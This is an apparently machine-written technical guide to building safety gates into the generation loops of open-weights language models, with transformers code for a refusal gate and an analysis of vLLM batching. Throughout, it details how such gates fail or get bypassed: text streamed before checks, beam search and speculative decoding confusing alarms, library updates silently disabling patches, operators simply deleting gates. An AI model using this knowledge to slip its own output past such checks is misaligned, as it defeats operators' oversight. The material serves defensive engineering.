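# Adding a safety gate to the generation code of open-weights language models

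## What is a safety gate, and where does it sit when a model writes text?

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a piece of text and returns a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. A second, much simpler program uses those scores to write an answer. It runs the function, picks one word or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats these steps, often hundreds or thousands of times. A safety gate is code in or around that second program. It computes a measure of risk during generation and changes, delays or stops the output when that measure is too high.

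Whoever runs the second program decides whether it has a gate, and anyone can run it for an open-weights model. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) calls a model open-weights when its developer releases the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and open source only when the developer also releases the training data and code. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi all have open weights, while Anthropic's Claude is available to the public only through an online interface. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the strongest open-weights model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by 93 days. The strongest American open-weights model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed them by 177 days.

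### One turn of the decoding loop

Programmers call the second program the decoding loop, or the sampling loop. It works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a user has just asked a model how to break into a neighbour's house. The model's whole vocabulary is three tokens, "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well", though real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens or more.

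The loop gives the user's text to the model, which runs one forward pass. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from earlier tokens. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. From the last layer's vector at the last position, the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. For example, the logits might be 2 for "Sure", 1 for "Sorry" and 0 for "Well".

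A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so the loop converts the logits z into probabilities p with a formula called softmax:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [sum of exp(z(j)) over all tokens j]

Here the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so "Sure" gets a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. The loop then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the loop picks "Sure", it appends it to the text, and the next forward pass runs on the user's question plus "Sure", so every later token depends on that one. The loop repeats until the model produces a special end-of-text token, the text reaches a length limit, or some other rule in the code stops it.

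The code can subtract 2 from the logit of "Sure" just before the softmax, or forbid the token by setting its logit to minus infinity.

| Token | Original logit | Original probability | With 2 subtracted from "Sure" | With "Sure" forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 2 | 66.5% | 21.2% | 0% |
| Sorry | 1 | 24.5% | 57.6% | 73.1% |
| Well | 0 | 9.0% | 21.2% | 26.9% |

Subtracting an amount d from one logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by exp(−d), which is about 0.135 for d = 2. The other tokens gain the freed probability in proportion to their existing probabilities, so "Sorry" stays 2.72 times as likely as "Well" in all three columns. The subtraction changes the greedy choice from "Sure" to "Sorry", but sampling still picks "Sure" about one time in five. Even banning "Sure" outright can let harmful text through, because a logit applies to a single token and harm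 usually depends on the whole sentence. The ban triples the probability of "Well", and a sentence that starts with "Well" can also end in burglary instructions.

Changing logits in this way is routine. Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, part of the manual for the widely used transformers library, describes a watermarking feature that adds a small bonus to the logits of a random subset of tokens so that a detector can later identify the text as machine-made. In the manual's example, the bonus is 2.5, which multiplies a token's odds by about twelve.

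Inside each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which it uses when processing later tokens. Later tokens never change these vectors, so the generation loop can store them in the KV cache. Hugging Face's *Caching* gives the example of predicting token 1,001, which requires the same information about the first 999 tokens that the model needed for token 1,000, plus information about token 1,000 itself. With the cache, each pass processes only the newest token. A gate that deletes a harmful word from the visible text must also delete its entries from the cache, or the word will continue to influence the text that follows.

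### What the file holds and what the code does

A downloaded model consists mostly of numbers. In the common safetensors format, a weights file is a short header followed by raw numerical data, and according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, it has no executable content. The file therefore cannot contain an executable instruction such as "stop if the risk exceeds 0.8". The numbers do encode tendencies learned in training, including a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

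Model weights often come with a small settings file, generation_config.json, which sets defaults such as which token ends the text. Hugging Face's *Text generation* shows that a caller can override these defaults in the same line of code that starts generation. If nobody sets a length limit, Hugging Face's library returns up to 20 tokens.

Everything else is the loop, and the loop is short. The caching manual fits a working one into fewer than ten lines of Python. In outline, with the places where a gate can go:

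```
text = prompt
repeat
    logits, hidden_states = model(text)
    -> a gate can read the hidden states and change the logits here
    token = choose(softmax(logits))
    text = text + token
    -> a gate can read the new text here, then stop or withhold it
until token is the end marker, or text is too long
```

The transformers library has built-in places to add code that changes token scores or stops generation. It can also return the hidden states for every generated token at every layer, as Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documents.

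### How far "without model surgery" stretches

Model surgery means changing a model's weights or architecture. Changing scores, ending generation early and reading hidden states clearly don't count as surgery. Neither does adding a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input. The probe needs training, but it is separate from the model and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Other methods are harder to place. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, sort interventions by where they act: on the input, on the model's internals or on the output. Their formulas make the differences easy to see:

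- A typical output method computes new logits as z − λ·z_ref, where z_ref holds the logits of a reference model whose preferences the method is meant to avoid and λ sets the strength.
- An activation edit replaces a hidden state X with X + α·v. The vector v is the average difference between hidden states on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, and α again sets the strength.
- A weight edit replaces a weight matrix W with P·W, where P filters out directions associated with toxic text.

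The weight edit is surgery because it produces a new weights file. Si and colleagues still count it as "training-free" because it needs no gradient descent, the step-by-step optimisation used in training. The training-free and surgery-free categories overlap but differ on some methods, such as a trained probe, which is surgery-free but not training-free.

The activation edit is the disputed case. *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper, reviews it among defences that work "without modifying the target model's weights". That is true of the file on disk, but from the edited layer onwards, the model's computation differs from that of the model its developers released. In Si and colleagues' experiments, internal methods also often made answers less useful, while output methods usually had little effect on usefulness.

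Switchable adapters go a step further. Ma, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRI*, work with models that take both images and text, and attach a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices B and A whose product the code adds to an existing weight matrix:

W' = W + g·(α/r)·B·A

The fraction α/r is a fixed scaling factor, and g is the gate, which is either 0 or 1. The model uses exactly the original matrix when g = 0 and different weights when g = 1, and the switch can happen in the middle of a sentence. If the loop uses a KV cache, returning to g = 0 doesn't fully restore the original behaviour, because keys and values computed with the adapter on stay in the cache unless the code recomputes them.

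Adapters and activation edits count as surgery if every forward pass must use only the released model, but not if it is enough that the operator, meaning whoever runs the loop and chooses its settings, can switch the gate off and have the original model back. The first, stricter test separates them from score changes in a practical way, since score changes need only the model's output, while activation edits and adapters need code that reaches inside the layers.

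### Four choices that make a gate

Designing a gate means choosing a signal, a threshold, an action and a rule for when text reaches the user. In SafeRI, the first three are unusually easy to see.

The signal is the number that represents risk. SafeRI feeds the last layer's hidden state at the newest position to a tiny classifier, which returns a probability that the answer is about to turn unsafe. *CLEAR* (2026), another adapter method, computes its score from the user's prompt alone, before the first token of the answer. This takes less computation, but Ma and colleagues note that the same harmful-looking request may produce a refusal in one run and usable details in another. To check that SafeRI's signal depended on the answer, they paired safe and unsafe openings to identical prompts. The classifier caught 92% of the unsafe openings, and 88.5% of its alarms were correct. NGSD, the method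 in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), works without a classifier. It runs a small safety-trained model alongside the main one and treats strong disagreement between their next-token probabilities as the warning.

The threshold sets how high the signal must rise before the gate acts. Ma and colleagues tried five settings on Qwen3.5-9B and compared each with the unmodified model, on an average of four safety benchmarks and one test of general ability. With the threshold at 0, the adapter is on from the second token onwards, and the average fell by 1.17 points. At 0.5 and 0.7 it still fell by almost half a point, but it rose by 1.46 points at 0.8 and by 0.89 at 0.9. They chose 0.8 and then reported their main results on largely the same benchmarks, so the gain is probably slightly overstated. The evidence for having a threshold at all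 looks stronger. Leaving the adapter on permanently raised the safety average from 86.56 to 89.41 but cut general ability from 67.85 to 60.44. The gated version reached 88.88 on safety and kept general ability at 67.64. Some gates, such as NGSD, also act only when the risk lasts, so that one odd token does not trigger them.

The action is what the code does once the signal crosses the threshold. SafeRI switches its adapter on for eight tokens and restarts the count at each new alarm. It acts one token late because the same forward pass produces both the risk score and the current logits, so the adapter can affect only the next pass. The token at which the alarm went off stays in the text. NGSD corrects the logits, so it can act within the same step. Simpler gates just end the answer.

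The release rule, the last of the four, is easy to forget and can undo the other three. Most chat programs show text as it appears. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, from the manual for its guardrails toolkit, describes checks that run on chunks of 200 tokens, with 50 tokens carried over from the previous chunk so that a sentence split between chunks still makes sense. By default, the user receives each chunk before the check runs on it. If the check fails, the stream ends with an error message, but the user may already have read 200 tokens that the gate was supposed to block. Setting stream_first to False makes the check run first, so the user never sees blocked text but waits longer for the first words and for each chunk after that.

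### Who runs the loop

The same gate can be very useful or useless, depending on who runs the generation loop and what that person wants. Most cases fall into one of three situations.

In the first case, the host of an open-weights model wants the gate. The host might be a company offering a chatbot or a school running a homework assistant. Users can send prompts and receive text but cannot change the code, so someone who wants harmful output has to trick both the model and the gate through the prompt.

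Other users run the model on their own and want the gate. A parent might set up a model on the family computer, or a programmer might not want a model to produce dangerous commands by accident. Nobody in these cases is trying to remove the gate, but it has to be easy to install, and it must not slow the model down or block harmless requests so often that the owner gives up on it.

The unwilling user also runs the model alone, but does not want the gate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes external safeguards as very valuable to release alongside open weights but "trivial" for such a user to disable. There are many signs that these users exist. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026 and counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately stripped out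 the safety training. It also found 1,643 applications built on such models on GitHub, a code-sharing site. About 43% of the applications mention Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, and 10a Labs classed a quarter as explicitly malicious. These counts don't measure how many people are involved. But deleting a gate from the generation loop takes less work than stripping refusals out of the weights, which makers have already done for thousands of downloadable models.

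## Where can a gate be inserted in Hugging Face transformers?

An operator can add a gate to the transformers library in six places without editing the library's files. All six involve generate(), the function that runs the decoding loop, or the model it calls. The following table describes them for version 5. The newest release listed in Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) is 5.22.2, from 6 November 2026.

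| Place | What the gate receives | What it can change | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward hook | The hidden states that one layer has just computed | Nothing, if it only reads them | During the forward pass |
| LogitsProcessor | The tokens so far and the scores for the next token | The scores | After the forward pass and before the choice of token |
| Streamer | Each newly chosen token | What the user receives | After the loop appends the token |
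| StoppingCriteria | The tokens so far, including the newest, and optionally the scores | Whether each answer continues | After the streamer |
| Function passed to custom_generate | The model, the prepared input, the processors and the criteria | Everything in the loop | In place of the built-in loop |
| Replacement for the private method _sample | The same as the built-in loop | Everything in the loop | Whenever generate() would use that method |

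### What each place offers

A logits processor suits most gates. It receives two tables, each with one row for each prompt in the batch. One holds the token ids so far, and the other holds the scores for the next token, with a column for each vocabulary entry. The processor returns a new table of scores. According to Hugging Face's *Generation*, the reference page for version 5.11, generate() adds a custom processor to those it builds from its own settings. A related argument, prefix_allowed_tokens_fn, takes a function that receives a row number and the tokens so far and returns a list of permitted next tokens. The function can ban or force tokens, but it can't make a token less likely without banning it.

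A stopping criterion returns true or false for each row, and true ends that row's answer. It can't add a refusal, so the answer breaks off. A criterion that computes risk from the scores works only if the caller sets both return_dict_in_generate=True and output_scores=True, because otherwise it doesn't receive the scores.

A streamer is an object with two methods. The loop calls put() with each new token and end() when generation finishes. A streamer can delay or drop tokens before they reach the user, but the model still continues from the original tokens. generate() also calls put() once with the prompt, before the first step, so a custom streamer usually has to skip the first call. An older edition of Hugging Face's generation guide describes this interface as still under development.

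A forward hook is a function that the operator attaches to a layer. PyTorch, the software that runs the model's calculations, calls the hook each time the layer finishes and passes it the layer's input and output. This lets a gate read the hidden states during generation. The hidden states that generate() returns come too late for a gate, because the whole answer already exists by then. A hook that returns nothing only reads, but if it returns a value, PyTorch uses that value as the layer's output, and the gate becomes an activation edit.

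Depending on the model and the release, a hook receives a layer's output either as a tensor (an array of numbers) or as a tuple whose first element is that tensor. Many hooks take `output[0]`, which is correct for the tuple. If the output is a plain tensor, `output[0]` is the first row of the batch, so the gate checks only one user's answer, and no error appears.

The argument custom_generate can take a function. generate() then prepares the input, processors and stopping criteria as usual, and the function runs the generation loop. Hugging Face's *生成策略*, the Chinese edition of the generation guide, has a nine-line example that is a reasonable start for a gate that needs full control. But the example reads the length limit from the first stopping criterion and never calls the criteria, so a gate added as a stopping criterion never runs. The example also keeps generating past the end-of-text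 token until it reaches the length limit.

A custom loop can also hang when the model runs on several GPUs. Some set-ups store a share of the weights on each GPU, so every GPU has to take part in every forward pass. If a gate ends the loop on one GPU, the others wait forever. The `synced_gpus` setting in `generate()` prevents this by keeping all the loops running until the length limit, and a custom loop has to follow this setting too.

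The last option is to replace the library's sampling method while the program runs, which programmers call monkey-patching. It takes one line:

```python
GenerationMixin._sample = gated_sample
```

Model classes inherit their generation code from GenerationMixin, so this line adds the gate to all code in the same process that samples through generate(). This is convenient for an operator who runs someone else's chat application and doesn't want to edit it. However, the underscore in _sample marks the method as private, and the library's developers can rename or bypass it in any release.

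### The order of one step

Whether a flagged token has already reached the user depends on the order of events within one step. Hugging Face's *DeepConf* shows a complete loop. A member of Hugging Face's staff published it as a custom decoding method that ends an answer when the model's average confidence falls too low. Each turn runs as follows:

1. The model runs a forward pass, and any hooks run with it.
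2. The logits processors change the scores.
3. The temperature, top-k and top-p settings change them further.
4. The loop chooses a token for each row.
5. Rows that have already finished get a padding token instead.
6. The loop appends the tokens to the text.
7. The loop passes the tokens to the streamer.
8. The stopping criteria run, followed by DeepConf's own confidence check.

The streamer receives each token before the stopping criteria check it. A processor runs earlier in the step, but the newest token it can read is the one from the previous step, which the streamer also has. A hook has the same limit, since hidden states exist only for tokens that the model has already processed. So a processor can prevent a token that can be identified from the scores alone, but a classifier that has to read the words always runs too late unless the text is held back, which only a streamer or a custom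 loop can do.

The library's TextStreamer prints one word at a time and holds back the newest word until a space shows that it is complete. A gate can't rely on this delay to withhold the last word, because when a stopping criterion ends the answer, the generation loop calls end(), which prints whatever is left.

Step 3 divides every score by the temperature T before the softmax, and low values of T make the output less random. The division also scales any penalty applied in step 2, so subtracting d from a token's score there multiplies the token's odds by exp(−d/T). For a penalty of 2, this factor is 0.135 at T = 1 but only 0.018 at T = 0.5. An operator who changes the temperature therefore has to retune the penalty.

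In step 5, DeepConf inserts padding only if the loop has an end-of-text criterion and a padding token. If either is missing, a row that a gate has stopped keeps receiving real tokens while any other row in the batch is running, and those tokens appear in the returned text.

DeepConf is a separate loop, so the built-in loop, _sample, could run its steps in a different order. The order is very likely the same, though, because DeepConf takes the same kinds of arguments as _sample and calls _sample when its confidence check is off. An operator can check an installed release in a minute by generating two tokens with a processor, a streamer and a stopping criterion that each print their own name.

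### A gate in about forty lines

The following processor runs a classifier every 16 tokens. Once the risk reaches the threshold, the processor forces a fixed refusal, one token per step. The code assumes that the operator has already loaded a model and its tokenizer tok (which converts text to token ids and back), and has defined a list of prompts and a function classify() that takes text and returns a risk between 0 and 1.

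```python
from transformers import LogitsProcessor, LogitsProcessorList

class RefusalGate(LogitsProcessor):
    def __init__(self, tok, classify, prompt_len, end_id,
                 every=16, threshold=0.8,
                 refusal=" I can't help with that."):
        self.tok = tok
        self.classify = classify
        self.prompt_len = prompt_len
        self.every = every
        self.threshold = threshold
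        self.script = tok.encode(refusal, add_special_tokens=False)
        self.script.append(end_id)
        self.alarm = {}      # row -> answer length at the alarm

    def __call__(self, input_ids, scores):
        answers = input_ids[:, self.prompt_len:]
        length = answers.shape[1]

        if length > 0 and length % self.every == 0:
            for row, ids in enumerate(answers):
                if row in self.alarm:
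                    continue
                text = self.tok.decode(ids, skip_special_tokens=True)
                if self.classify(text) >= self.threshold:
                    self.alarm[row] = length

        scores = scores.clone()
        for row, start in self.alarm.items():
            step = min(length - start, len(self.script) - 1)
            scores[row] = float("-inf")
            scores[row, self.script[step]] = 0.0
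        return scores

tok.padding_side = "left"
inputs = tok(prompts, return_tensors="pt", padding=True).to(model.device)
gate = RefusalGate(tok, classify, inputs["input_ids"].shape[1],
                   tok.eos_token_id)
output = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=200,
                        logits_processor=LogitsProcessorList([gate]))
```

The gate's only state is the dictionary `alarm`, which stores the length of each flagged row's answer when the alarm went off. The gate subtracts that length from the current length to get the position in the refusal. It then sets the score of the refusal token at that position to 0 and every other score in the row to minus infinity. Dividing 0 by the temperature leaves it at 0, and the softmax gives that token a probability of 100%, so greedy decoding and sampling both pick it.

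Padding on the left makes all answers start in the same column, so one prompt_len works for the whole batch. The variable end_id has to be a token that ends generation for this model, which for some chat models is an end-of-turn marker rather than the tokenizer's default. Each call to generate() needs a new gate. If the operator reuses an old one, an alarm from the previous conversation forces a refusal in the next conversation in that row.

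In the following trace, every word is one token, the gate runs a check every four tokens, and the refusal is "I cannot help" plus an end marker. Row 0 belongs to the user who wants to break into a neighbour's house, and row 1 to someone making onion soup. The risk scores are invented.

| Answer length when the gate runs | Risk in row 0 | Next token in row 0 | Risk in row 1 | Next token in row 1 |
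|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no check | First | no check | Chop |
| 4 | 0.35 | that | 0.01 | fry |
| 8 | 0.91 | I (forced) | 0.01 | until |
| 9 | no check | cannot (forced) | no check | they |
| 10 | no check | help (forced) | no check | turn |
| 11 | no check | end marker (forced) | no check | golden |
| 12 | no check | padding | 0.02 | and |

At length 4, row 0 reads "First find a window", which could come from an article about cleaning. At length 8 it reads "First find a window that has no lock", and the risk passes 0.8. The gate stores 8 for row 0 and forces the refusal over the next four steps, while row 1 continues normally. From length 12 on, the gate still sets row 0's scores to force the end marker, but the loop replaces the marker with padding because the row has finished.

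The burglar's complete answer is "First find a window that has no lock I cannot help". The refusal doesn't remove the eight words before it, and if the application streams its text, the user has already read them. An application that waits for the complete answer can easily cut them from the front, because `gate.alarm[0]` holds the number of words to cut.

For streaming, the operator needs a streamer that shares information with the gate. The streamer's put() method only adds tokens to a waiting list. After each clean check, the gate calls a method that sends the waiting tokens to the user. After an alarm, the gate deletes them. If the gate checked every four tokens and the second check raised an alarm, the user would receive "First find a window" but none of "that has no lock". A longer interval between checks requires fewer classifier runs but makes the user wait longer for each piece of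 text.

A gate that checks every 16 tokens never checks a 15-token answer and can miss up to 15 tokens at the end of a longer one. The streamer's `end()` method should run the classifier once more on the full answer before sending the remaining tokens. A smaller problem is that the length limit can cut off the refusal. If the gate stops the answer at token 192 and the limit is 200, only the first eight tokens of the refusal fit.

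RefusalGate does not depend on a particular model, so an operator can keep a class like it in a separate Python package. Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich distribute *SafeNudge*, a library of safeguards that act during generation, as such a package.

### Beam search

RefusalGate works with greedy decoding and ordinary sampling. generate() switches to beam search when the caller or the model's settings file sets num_beams above 1. The loop then keeps several candidate answers per prompt, called beams, and returns the one with the highest total score. Beam search breaks the gate in two ways.

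In beam search, each row holds one candidate continuation, so several rows belong to the same prompt. With two prompts and four beams, the processor receives eight rows, and rows 0 and 1 both hold candidates for the first prompt. The loop sorts the candidates after every step, which can move them to different rows. If the gate flags row 0 and forces "I" to begin a refusal, the flagged text may be in row 1 at the next step. The gate then forces "cannot" into row 0, which now holds a different candidate, and leaves the flagged text unrestricted after "I".

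In beam search, processors also receive log probabilities instead of raw logits, according to Hugging Face's reference page on generation utilities. A score of 0 means a probability of 100%, so setting a forced token's score to 0 doesn't lower the beam's total. Suppose two beams both stand at −10 after eight tokens. Four forced tokens leave the flagged beam at −10, while four ordinary tokens at −1 each take the other beam to −14. The search then ranks the refusal higher, even if the other beam was harmless. Keeping the forced tokens' original scores is worse for safety. If each refusal token is very unlikely, with a score of −8 for example, the flagged beam drops to −42 and the search discards the refusal.

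One possible fix is to check each row's text at every step for the beginning of a refusal. For most operators, it is simpler to pass `num_beams=1` explicitly and make the gate raise an error when the number of rows is unexpected.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in one pass. Hugging Face's *Assisted decoding* limits it to one prompt at a time, so rows can't get mixed up. But the text the processor sees can get shorter between calls, because the library needs processed scores at every drafted position to check a draft, and the large model may reject drafted tokens after the processor has run on them.

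Suppose the answer has six tokens, the draft adds four and the gate checks every four tokens. The library calls the gate at lengths 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. At length 8, the classifier reads six real tokens and two drafted ones and raises an alarm, so the gate stores 8. The large model then replaces the first drafted token with its own, which leaves an answer of seven tokens. When the library next calls the gate, at length 7, the gate computes its position in the refusal as 7 − 8 = −1. Python treats index −1 as the last item of a list, which here is the end marker. The answer therefore stops after seven tokens, without a refusal, because the classifier flagged drafted tokens that never became part of the answer.

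The repair takes one extra line. Before each check, the gate should delete any alarm whose stored length is equal to or greater than the current length:

```python
self.alarm = {r: s for r, s in self.alarm.items() if s < length}
```

In ordinary decoding, this line changes nothing, since the answer is always longer than the stored number by the next step.

In speculative decoding, the loop can accept several tokens before it runs the stopping criteria, so the length can jump from 15 to 19. A criterion that checks only when the length is a multiple of 16 would then miss the check at 16. It should instead store the length at its last check and check again once at least 16 more tokens have been added. Speculative decoding is easy to turn on by accident because it doesn't need a second model. Setting `prompt_lookup_num_tokens` turns it on, and the library then drafts tokens by copying repeated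 phrases from the prompt.

### Scores that are not the model's own

A gate may use the model's next-token probabilities as its signal, for example the probability of "Sorry". The library records these values as "logits" before any processors run and as "scores" after all of them have run. Stopping criteria receive "scores".

Whether a gate reads processed or unprocessed scores can change its decision. In the three-token example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, "Sorry" has a probability of 24.5%. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the probability drops to 11.7%. With top-k set to 1, which keeps only the highest-scoring token, it is 0%. A gate that triggers whenever "Sorry" falls below 20% would trigger in the second and third cases but not the first, although the model produces the same logits in all three.

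The record of unprocessed logits can be wrong. The DeepConf loop from Hugging Face stores the unprocessed values only after the processors have run, so if a processor changes its input in place instead of copying it, the stored "raw" logits contain the changed numbers. RefusalGate avoids this by making a copy with `scores.clone()`. Without the copy, the model would appear 100% certain of the refusal to anyone who later studied the stored logits to set a better threshold.

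Two gates in the same generation loop can interfere when one reads scores that the other has changed. DeepConf computes confidence from the processed scores, as the average negative log-probability of the tokens that the loop could have chosen but didn't. When RefusalGate forces a token, no such alternatives remain, and DeepConf records a confidence of 0. By default, DeepConf averages confidence over 2,048 tokens and ends the answer when the average falls below 17. An eight-token refusal lowers this average by only 0.4%. If an operator shortens the window to 16 tokens, the same refusal halves the average, and DeepConf may end the answer partway through the refusal.

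### Deleting tokens from a running answer

RefusalGate only adds tokens. A gate that deletes some and tries again, a technique called rollback, needs a custom loop and has to keep the text and the KV cache consistent. The cache needs one more deletion than the text. For example, with a prompt of 10 tokens and an answer of 8, the text and the cache both cover 18 tokens after the forward pass. If the gate deletes the last 5 tokens, the text has 13. The next forward pass processes token 13 again to get scores for token 14, which adds token 13 to the cache. The gate must therefore delete 6 entries from the cache, leaving 12. If it deletes only 5, token 13 ends up in the cache twice, and the model continues as if the text contained that token twice in a row.

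The loop also has to shorten the attention mask, a list that marks which positions the model may use, and reset any position counter it keeps. Failing to shorten the mask usually causes an error about mismatched sizes, but leaving old entries in the cache may not cause any error.

Batches make this harder because all rows share one cache of a single length. Cutting six entries for row 0 also cuts six from row 1, whose text was fine. The loop can instead mask the deleted positions only in row 0, or take row 0 out of the batch and continue generating it separately.

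In some newer models, cutting the cache isn't enough even for a single prompt. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes Flint, a model added in version 5.21.0. Most of its layers use only the current token and the previous 512, so their caches can discard anything older. After a deletion, the model needs some of the discarded entries again. Other models have linear-attention layers, which combine all earlier tokens into one running summary, so the cache has no separate entry to remove for the deleted word. The same release also changed how code reads these caches. The safe method for any model is to empty the cache and process all the remaining text again, which takes one long forward pass per rollback.

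### Words split across tokens

A gate that bans single tokens can miss a word because the model can write it with other tokens. The word "bomb" has three gaps between its four letters, and a tokenizer can split or join the word at each gap, so there are up to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to write it. A word of n letters can be written in up to 2^(n−1) ways. Not all of the pieces will exist in a given vocabulary, but single letters usually do, so a model can often still write the word after the gate has banned its most common token. Versions with a capital letter or a leading space usually have their own token ids too.

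RefusalGate avoids most of this by decoding the full answer so far before each check, so the classifier receives words instead of token ids. The last word may still be incomplete. If the text at token 16 ends with "instructions for making dyna", the classifier might miss a word it would catch one token later, and the next check isn't until token 32. Delaying the check by one or two tokens when the answer ends mid-word would partly fix this. Emojis and rare Chinese characters can also take several tokens, and an incomplete one decodes to a placeholder symbol.

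The refusal can have the same problem. Without its leading space, the forced text would join onto the unfinished word and produce "dynaI can't help with that."

### Updates that switch the gate off

Custom processors, stopping criteria and `custom_generate` are documented public interfaces, and updates rarely break them. Replacing `_sample` at run time is much riskier because the library changes quickly. *Transformers v5*, the release notes for version 5.0.0, describes the first major release in five years, with 1,200 commits since the previous minor release and several rewrites of the library's internals. Five releases came out between 26 October and 6 November 2026. One of them, 5.21.1, fixed a bug that had stopped another program, vLLM, from loading custom model code.

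Some of these changes cause an obvious error. LM-Polygraph, an open-source library that measures how uncertain a model is, has its own sampling method and imports several classes from inside transformers, which version 5.0 renamed. *Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.ensemble_utils.ensemble_sample* now tries the old names first and uses the new ones if the import fails. An operator whose gate breaks this way finds out immediately because the program doesn't start.

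A silent failure is much more dangerous. If generate() begins to use a different method, nothing calls the replacement for _sample, and the model answers without a gate. Development work on the library shows how this could happen. SemanticDiff's *Move EOS tracking to CPU in _static_sample to avoid blocking device sync* shows a change to a second sampling method, _static_sample, which checks for the end of the text in its own code instead of through the stopping criteria, because the usual check can take about 40 milliseconds on some specialised chips. SemanticDiff's *Add custom_generate integration analysis to investigation notes* contains a recommendation that generate() should choose this method automatically. If a release includes that change, a gate attached to _sample would stop working for every request that uses _static_sample.

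Whole features also move out of the library. Older editions of the generation guide list contrastive search and diverse beam search among the built-in methods, but the version 5.11 reference lists only greedy decoding, sampling, beam search with or without sampling, and assisted decoding. According to a reply in the forum thread *Num_beam_groups removed in V5?*, the developers moved diverse beam search from the library to a separate online repository. A program that loads its decoding method from such a repository runs that repository's loop, so replacing _sample has no effect on it.

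The guide's advice for code that relies on private methods is to fix the exact version of transformers in the list of required software. This prevents unexpected changes, but it also delays security fixes such as the one in 5.22.2, which strengthened the isolation of the templates that format chat prompts. The operator will eventually have to update, and needs a test to confirm that the gate still works. The simplest test replaces the classifier with a function that always returns 1.0, then generates 50 tokens with each combination of settings that the application uses. Every answer should turn into the refusal at the first check. The live system can also count how often the gate runs during each request and withhold the answer if the count is zero.

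## Does the gate travel with the model to other software?

RefusalGate works only in programs that call generate() from the transformers library. The same weights also run in other programs, called inference engines, each with its own decoding loop. vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM are engines for serving many users from powerful GPUs, while llama.cpp also runs models on ordinary computers. An operator who moves a model to one of these engines loses the gate unless somebody rewrites it for that engine.

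| Engine | How the operator adds a gate | Can the gate read the answer so far? |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | A Python class that the engine loads when it starts | Yes |
| SGLang | A Python class sent along with each request | No |
| TensorRT-LLM, through NVIDIA Dynamo | A Python object attached to each request | Yes |
| llama.cpp | C++ code | Yes |

### Rows that change owner in vLLM

vLLM puts requests from different users into one batch, so that a single forward pass produces the next token for all of them. Requests join and leave the batch while others are still running. In ordinary transformers decoding, a row belongs to the same prompt from the first token to the last, which is why RefusalGate can store an alarm under a row number. In vLLM, that row may belong to a different user one step later.

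vLLM's *Logits Processors* explains how a processor keeps up with these changes in the engine's version 1 interface. A processor is a class with three main methods:

- update_state() runs at the start of every step and receives a list of changes to the batch, or None if nothing changed.
- apply() receives the table of raw scores, with one row per request, and returns the changed table.
- is_argmax_invariant() returns true if the processor never changes which token has the highest score.

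Unlike a transformers processor, apply() doesn't receive any text. When a request joins the batch, update_state() receives its prompt and a reference to the list of answer tokens. That list grows as the model writes, so the processor has to keep the reference to read later tokens.

In the documentation's example, requests A, B, C and D occupy rows 0 to 3. A and C have finished, and a new request, E, is waiting.

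| Change | Row 0 | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the step | A | B | C | D |
| E replaces A | E | B | C | D |
| C leaves | E | B | empty | D |
| D moves to the empty row | E | B | D | – |
| Rows 0 and 1 swap | B | E | D | – |

The last swap only makes the calculation faster. Suppose B is the burglar's request and E asks for an onion soup recipe. The gate has raised an alarm for B in row 1 and started to force a refusal. If the gate handles arrivals and departures but ignores moves, the alarm stays in row 1 after E takes B's place. E's user gets a refusal instead of a recipe, and B's answer continues without restriction.

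An alarm for D would instead raise an error, because the gate would look for row 3 in a table that has only rows 0 to 2. An error at this point can stop the whole engine, according to a comment about numbers that are too large in one of vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* examples.

The following method avoids both problems by moving each request's record along with the request:

```python
def update_state(self, update):
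    if update is None:
        return
    for row in update.removed:
        self.state.pop(row, None)
    for row, params, prompt_ids, answer_ids in update.added:
        self.state[row] = {"answer": answer_ids, "alarm": None}
    for a, b, kind in update.moved:
        record_a = self.state.pop(a, None)
        record_b = self.state.pop(b, None)
        if record_a is not None:
            self.state[b] = record_a
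        if kind == MoveDirectionality.SWAP and record_b is not None:
            self.state[a] = record_b
```

In vLLM, a processor must apply removals first, then additions, then moves. A test that sends one request at a time won't reveal a mistake in this order, because a batch of one has nothing to move. A useful test sends several overlapping requests of different lengths, only some of which should trigger the gate.

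Version 1 also has a wrapper class, AdapterLogitsProcessor, that does this bookkeeping. The operator writes a processor for a single request, and the wrapper keeps one copy for each request. This is the easiest way to port RefusalGate, but according to vLLM, the wrapper handles the rows one after another, which can be too slow for a busy server.

### When the engine skips the gate

A processor that never changes the top token has no effect on greedy decoding. One example is min-p, which removes unlikely tokens. vLLM saves time by skipping such processors when every request in the batch is greedy. It calls is_argmax_invariant() once, at startup, to identify which processors it can skip.

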